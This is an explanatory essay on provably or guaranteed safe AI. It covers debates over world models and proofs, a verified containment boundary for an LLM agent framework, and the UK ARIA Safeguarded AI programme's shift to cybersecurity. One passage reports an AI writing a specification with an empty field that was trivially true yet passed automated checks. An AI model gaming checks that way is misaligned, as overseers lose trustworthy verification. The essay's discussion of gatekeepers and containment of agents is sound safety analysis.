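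Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesisers to operate only after receiving a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for randomised testing of Python programs, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not yet know what much human RNA does.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a narrower goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much more realistic, since the machine could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, though it would not catch any missing from the list. Their fuller example requires a bound on the risk from any given sequence, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies again.

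They suggest that the model allow a set of possible human actions and that the proof cover all of them. This works for electricity demand because the range is narrow. If a nurse might do anything after reading a chatbot's answer, no answer is provably harmless. A guarantee therefore has to assume some limit on what people do, and the model has to include a justification for that limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But the AI might rely on a model that no person could audit. It would also need only one working plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan that could do harm.

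### Missing measurements

Even a perfect set of rules needs an initial state to work from, and the critic doubted that anyone could measure a body or a brain in enough detail to supply one. In 2024 a team that included Google researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

Proofs can tolerate imprecise measurements if they use intervals guaranteed to contain the true values, as Omohundro proposes. Suppose the hospital's battery meter reads 400 but may be off by 20. The verifier assumes the lowest value, 380, and requires the generator to produce at least 220 instead of 200. The guarantee still holds, but the hospital burns a little more fuel.

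This answer works well for a battery, but in a system where small differences grow, the intervals widen until they include both safe and unsafe outcomes. Omohundro acknowledges that simple interval methods can give very loose bounds on complex functions, and expects AI to find tighter ones. Better mathematics can remove the looseness caused by the method, but it can't remove uncertainty about the starting point.

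### Does the model match the world?

Hatfield-Dodds's most general objection is that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather researchers spent that time asking directly which dangers worry them and why each would or would not occur.

No proof can establish that a model is accurate, because every proof starts from assumptions about the world. Evidence of accuracy has to come from observation, and a strong guarantee needs a lot of it. Suppose the hospital wants a 99 percent chance that its model stays accurate for a year. The chance of an error in any hour then has to be below about one in 870,000. To support that figure at 95 percent confidence from observation alone, engineers would need about 300 years of records without an error.

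Three hundred similar hospitals could collect those records in a year, but the engineers would have to assume that the hospitals are alike and that next year will resemble this one. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise safety testing for relying on such assumptions. They defend their own approach by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators could then challenge, for instance, the figure of 500 for peak demand, although an explicit assumption can still be false.

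An adversary makes the calculation less reliable, because the formula with ε requires the limit on errors to hold at every step, whatever has happened before. Omohundro points out that an adversary may be able to influence events that look random. For example, someone who wanted a blackout could switch on equipment when the battery was lowest.

The best remedy is often to change the world to fit the model. The hospital could install a circuit breaker that disconnects the laundry before demand reaches 500. The limit would then depend on a simple device that engineers can inspect, so they would need far fewer records of past demand. No equivalent device exists for a virus or for public opinion.

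Both sides cite rowhammer, an attack on computer memory, as evidence. A program that rapidly accesses some memory cells can electrically disturb neighbouring cells and change data it has no permission to access. A proof about the program's logic would miss this. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, uses the attack to explain why proof is the wrong standard. The website warns that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so this criticism doesn't come from complacency about the danger.

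Omohundro draws the opposite lesson from rowhammer. He wants a formal model of the electrical effect behind it, and AI tools that rewrite programs so that they provably never trigger that effect. This could well defeat rowhammer, but researchers can model the effect only because they already know about it. The new proof would depend on the electrical model and would not protect against effects the model leaves out.

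A buyer also needs to know that a proof describes the machine they are buying. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will let rivals cooperate with minimal trust, and compare this to nuclear treaties in which each side can check the other's activities. A proof checker can confirm the mathematics, but somebody still has to inspect the machine for faulty parts or a hidden connection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. That might reduce the need for inspection, provided the sensors detect every kind of attack.

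### Competing with general AI

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of turning what AI has learned into verified programs, but doubts that the resulting programs could match machine learning at the tasks it does best. If they can't, people would keep using neural networks for those tasks, and the risks would remain. He also thinks that offering only tools that answer questions would be unstable, because someone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot.

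Tegmark and Omohundro had argued that neural networks are special because of how they learn, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. This depends on whether people or AI can write the algorithm down. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist, who can usually write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises their mother the way they do. It lists converting learned algorithms into ordinary software as a research priority, but also describes this as a way to reduce what an AI can do, which supports part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection.

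*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark 2025) conjectures that smarter networks will be able to put a larger share of their knowledge into code. It reports that AI could write verified programs in 82 percent of cases with Dafny, 44 percent with Rust and 27 percent with Lean. These figures measure how well AI writes and verifies programs, not how much of a network's own ability can become a program, so they don't test the conjecture.

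### A verified boundary around an agent

The most concrete recent result uses almost no world model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the core of PocketFlow, a small framework for building LLM agents. It proves that, for any action the AI can express through the framework's interface, the agent can read files only in its workspace, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps.

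AI wrote the specification, the model of the framework and the proof. It used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens in each of four runs, which covered two agents. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first deductive proof of an agent framework.

The guarantee does not weaken as the AI becomes more capable, as long as every effect on the outside world passes through the verified interface. A bug in Python or the operating system could let the AI bypass that interface. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the AI tells the truth. At the hospital, such a proof could ensure that an agent uses only the generator controls, but not that it produces enough electricity.

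The experiment also showed that a flawed specification can pass automatic checks. Moon and Varshney normally hid the program's code from the AI while it wrote the safety property, so that the AI could not simply describe what the program already did. When they let it see the code for the second agent, it left one field of the specification empty. The rule about that field was then trivially true, just as "every visitor on this list has a pass" is true of an empty list. The specification passed all three of their quality checks, and they concluded that they needed another.

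Broader world models are at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose errors they can measure and correct as they go. It cites earlier work on parts of this approach but presents the whole as a vision. No published system seems to combine a broad world model, a comprehensive safety specification and a verifier for a general-purpose AI.

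### Is past non-adoption good evidence?

The critic also pointed out that engineers rarely use formal methods and have no proofs of the proposed kind for drones or DNA synthesisers today. Omohundro agreed that low use is some evidence of big challenges. But he wrote that "these are extraordinary times", because AI will create more powerful adversaries and become much better at mathematics, so both the need for proofs and the means of producing them might change quickly.

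He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and Claude's Iris proofs suggest this was a good forecast. He also expected this ability to "open the floodgates" for safety applications. That has not happened yet, since formal verification is still rare in production systems.

His reply deals mainly with the economic barrier. Cheaper proofs help when people can already describe the system and what they want from it, but they don't provide a usable model of the human body or evidence that a hospital's demand stays below 500. Omohundro expects AI to help build formal models too, but offered no comparable evidence that it would soon do so for biology or society.

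Omohundro also suspected that society would not make big changes until AI had caused disasters, and he warned that the transition might bring great hardship and loss of life. When Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against some of the projects he had proposed, Omohundro said he was arguing that they should happen, not that they would.

Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* had listed 14 such projects, including a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", since the proof needs a model of a physical object and a definition of an attack. He offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would produce such a lock by the end of 2026. He also said he had declined to co-author the 2024 paper, which he found uncritical about formal verification and too dismissive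 of other methods.

One of that paper's authors accepted the bet in the comments on the *Provably Safe AI* article. Another commenter suggested first defining what counts as picking a lock, and asked whether a custom-built device that defeats the lock in a surprising way would count. The author later put his chance of winning below 10 percent. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had.

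## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme: a funded attempt that changed course

The wider idea of guaranteed safe AI already had a public funder, although nobody had started on Goldhaber and Omohundro's unpickable lock. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a civilian body modelled on DARPA, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 and plans to finish it at the end of 2027. ARIA listed the budget as £59 million on its *Safeguarded AI* page shortly before the programme changed course in November 2025, and still gave the same total in December 2026.

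### A gatekeeper for powerful AI

Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan was to build a gatekeeper, an AI system that works out what another AI's actions would do in the real world and lets it operate only within agreed limits. The gatekeeper would put into practice the world model, specification and verifier of guaranteed safe AI. Frontier AI models would do much of the work, such as helping experts describe a power grid mathematically and searching for proofs. ARIA would also fund ways to train controllers that are easy to verify, with a simpler backup to take over whenever verification fails.

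One of Dalrymple's example specifications limits the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If an AI runs a hospital's emergency power and a ward loses power, the outage counts against the AI only if the ward would have kept its power had the AI done nothing. A controller that never does anything would pass, so the designers also need a performance requirement. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness.

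He divided the programme into three areas, each of which was to answer a common objection.

| Area in 2024 | Objection | Planned answer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Tools with which experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and specifications | Expanded and renamed Tooling |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification could not compete economically | A trained controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | Cancelled |
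| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | An organisation that runs one in production | Redirected to cybersecurity |

Dalrymple's criteria for choosing applications were partly a concession to critics who doubt that anyone can model biology or society. He wanted problems that scientists already understood and could measure, and in which small differences in starting conditions do not make the prediction unreliable. Balancing a power grid meets these criteria well, but his list of candidates also included weather prediction, which is a poor fit.

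Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would change the strategic choices of governments and AI companies. In his simplified game, players cooperate by using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute danger from AI has passed. Their choice depends on how long they think that will take and how much of AI's economic value they think they can enjoy in the meantime. He placed current perceptions at 30 years of research and 3 percent of the profits from unconstrained AI, at which nobody wants to cooperate. A successful programme would shift perceptions to 13 years and 6 percent, at which cooperating becomes rational for players who expect the others to cooperate too. These figures were modelling assumptions with no measurements behind them.

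### The cancelled machine learning grant

ARIA had set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for machine learning. It planned to give all of this to one non-profit organisation, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. ARIA opened the final competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

ARIA never awarded the grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and that general models would probably soon do much of what the grant was supposed to pay for. Close to the deadline, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

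His forecast about proofs has held up well, since general models can now prove thousands of lemmas in a framework such as Iris. But the grant also covered training controllers that perform well and are easy to verify, and a model that is good at writing proofs does not necessarily produce such controllers. No funded part of the programme now seems to be aimed at showing that certified controllers can outperform uncertified ones, so the objection about competitiveness remains unanswered.

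The £18 million went to the tools. Dalrymple planned to release them as open source, and expected AI companies to use them in training because a proof checker is harder for a model to fool than a set of tests. He also had a new idea for a demonstration, a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

### The 2026 thesis

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, later took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme also changed course because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

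ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications that combine software with physical systems. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than an ordinary chatbot. The plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper provides little protection when people can use an equally capable model without one.

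Rapid AI progress helped the plan by making proofs easier to produce, but it also brought dangerous capabilities into general use before anyone had built the gatekeeper.

ARIA let the existing application projects run to completion. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the processes they described and looked for uses of verified AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that HASH is working with industrial partners, but gives no results from a deployed system.

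Most of the theory work continued as well. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed at least 11 theory projects as active in September 2026. The researchers are trying to develop a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. Engineers currently describe such systems in many separate notations. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this work to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases.

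Other teams are building the software. Ammann wants a shared store of models, specifications and proofs that can reject an update that lacks a valid proof. Many AI agents would work on their own copies and merge the results. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, reports that the programme had funded much of his collaborators' work over the past year on Automerge, an existing tool for this kind of merging.

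### The cybersecurity call

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to build and verify security-critical software. Ammann (2026) invited applications in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, where she wrote that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument" because they require so much time and expertise. She thought AI might now reduce those requirements enough for formal methods to protect critical software on a large scale.

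ARIA's call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that defenders can gain a lasting advantage. An attacker looks for an input that makes a program do something its designers did not intend. If the designers specify every permitted behaviour and prove that the program stays within it, no such input exists.

ARIA limits this claim to attacks that work purely by sending data to a computer. The claim excludes attacks that deceive employees, exploit a badly configured system or tamper with a supplier's products. By the estimates ARIA cites, the attacks it covers account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cybercrime, so even complete success would leave most of that cost.

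One suggested project is a verified control plane, the software that tells each device on a private network which others it may contact. Suppose the hospital's robots and control desk use such a network. A thief steals robot 3, and the desk revokes its access. The specification requires that only authorised devices can find and reach each other, and that this stays true whenever somebody adds a device, changes a key or revokes access. A proof that the software meets this specification would therefore rule out old settings still letting robot 3 reach the lifts. But the proof would assume that the hospital issues identities correctly. If a clerk registered the thief's laptop as a new robot, the software would let it in without violating the specification.

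ARIA acknowledges that specifications may be incomplete and that engineers may overlook real attacks, so it also wanted an independent red team. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A building team spends six weeks writing and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week studying the red team's report and choosing their next target. The red team can watch the work from the start, so it has time to prepare. Even so, surviving one week of attack is weaker evidence than surviving six, as the rebuilt helicopter did.

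The planned budgets show how AI shifts spending on proof from people towards computing. ARIA expected each building team to have two to four people and a grant of £2.5 to £3.5 million, and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles, computing could cost up to £1.4 million, nearly half of a £3 million grant, whereas the seL4 team spent its money mostly on people.

ARIA also tried to get the results used outside the laboratory. Teams need a credible plan for adoption before they receive money. If a team takes no steps towards deployment or commercial use within a year of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release its software openly. All specifications and proofs must be public in any case. These terms address a weakness of earlier agent research, in which researchers could publish a tool and move on. However, the terms cannot make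 a hospital or a power company adopt the resulting tools.

### What Keystone would prove

Keystone, Donaldson's project with colleagues at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, received funding from this call. It targets inference software, the programs that run a trained language model and send its answers to users. The specification is f, the function that gives the next token from the model's weights and the text so far.

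A simple program could compute f directly, but it would be too slow for a commercial service, so real inference software takes shortcuts. For example, it reuses earlier work when two requests begin with the same text (prefix caching), and it processes requests from many users together on one graphics processor. Donaldson wants to prove that software with such optimisations still computes f, and thinks that failing to keep users' data apart could be very serious.

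Suppose two hospitals use the same server, and a bug in the cache mixes up their requests. One hospital might receive an answer based on the other's patient notes. A proof that each answer equals f applied to the hospital's own text would rule this out, because the other hospital's notes are not among the inputs. The proof would not rule out a leak through timing, since an unusually fast reply could reveal that someone else had recently sent the same text.

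The proof would not cover the model's behavior. If a nurse asks whether a corridor is open and the model gives a false "yes", the verified software delivers that answer unchanged. To rule that out, researchers would need a specification of honest answers, which neural network verification also lacks.

Verified inference software could still make AI safer. In its call, ARIA asks for protection against people who steal a model's weights or tamper with its answers, and a well-behaved model is of little use if an attacker can change its answers before they reach the user. But the same software would protect a badly behaved model equally well.

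Users also need to know that a company is running the software it verified. Ammann describes this as a general problem, since a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic approach to a related problem. A provider commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced each answer. A user could then detect whether a routing service had secretly substituted another model to save money. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. As with Keystone, the proof would be valid whether or not the answer was honest.

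### A retreat or a first step

The new plan looks like a retreat to an area where formal methods had already succeeded. Both Dalrymple's interview and the cybersecurity call cite HACMS as evidence that the approach works, and Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive. The original programme was supposed to answer the objection that nobody can specify safety in the real world. Cybersecurity largely avoids that objection, because engineers can specify who may open a network connection without modelling patients, storms or public opinion.

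Ammann presents cybersecurity as the first step, followed by distributed software and hardware, and then by energy, transport and medical devices. This order makes sense because AI has made attacks on software a more urgent problem and, as Dalrymple points out, feedback comes much faster in information technology than elsewhere. HACMS also left open whether anyone can verify software of this kind quickly and cheaply enough for ordinary use.

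The change is a sensible response to faster AI progress, but it is a retreat from testing guaranteed safe AI, because the most disputed part of that proposal is the world model. Even if a verified network withstood every attack, engineers would learn nothing from that about whether the hospital's demand for electricity will stay below 500 kilowatt-hours. The continuing theory work still pursues the harder goal, but a mathematical language for world models is not evidence that any particular model is accurate.

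ARIA stopped before any team had built the planned gatekeeper, and it cited timing and politics, so the cancellations are also not evidence that the harder goal is impossible. A failed attempt to build it would have revealed more about the technical barrier.

### Results and open questions in late 2026

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first projects were due to start on 1 September, so their first cycle would have ended in late October. ARIA does not appear to have published any red-team reports, and there is no public sign that anyone outside the teams is using a component they have verified. Donaldson's November account of Keystone describes plans. In December ARIA was still accepting applications from more teams.

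Ammann's first open question is how much the programme depends on the AI it uses. She writes that even with proof checkers, the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, partly because AI will also help write the specifications. She asks whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

She also asks who will maintain the open-source tools after the funding ends, and how verified software can enter everyday use without losing the assurance that made it valuable. The agent platforms had a similar maintenance problem, and the original developers of JADE eventually stopped working on it.

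Another open question is whether the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity quickly enough to justify a new call for applications in 2027. Teams funded through that call would have less than a year before the programme ends.
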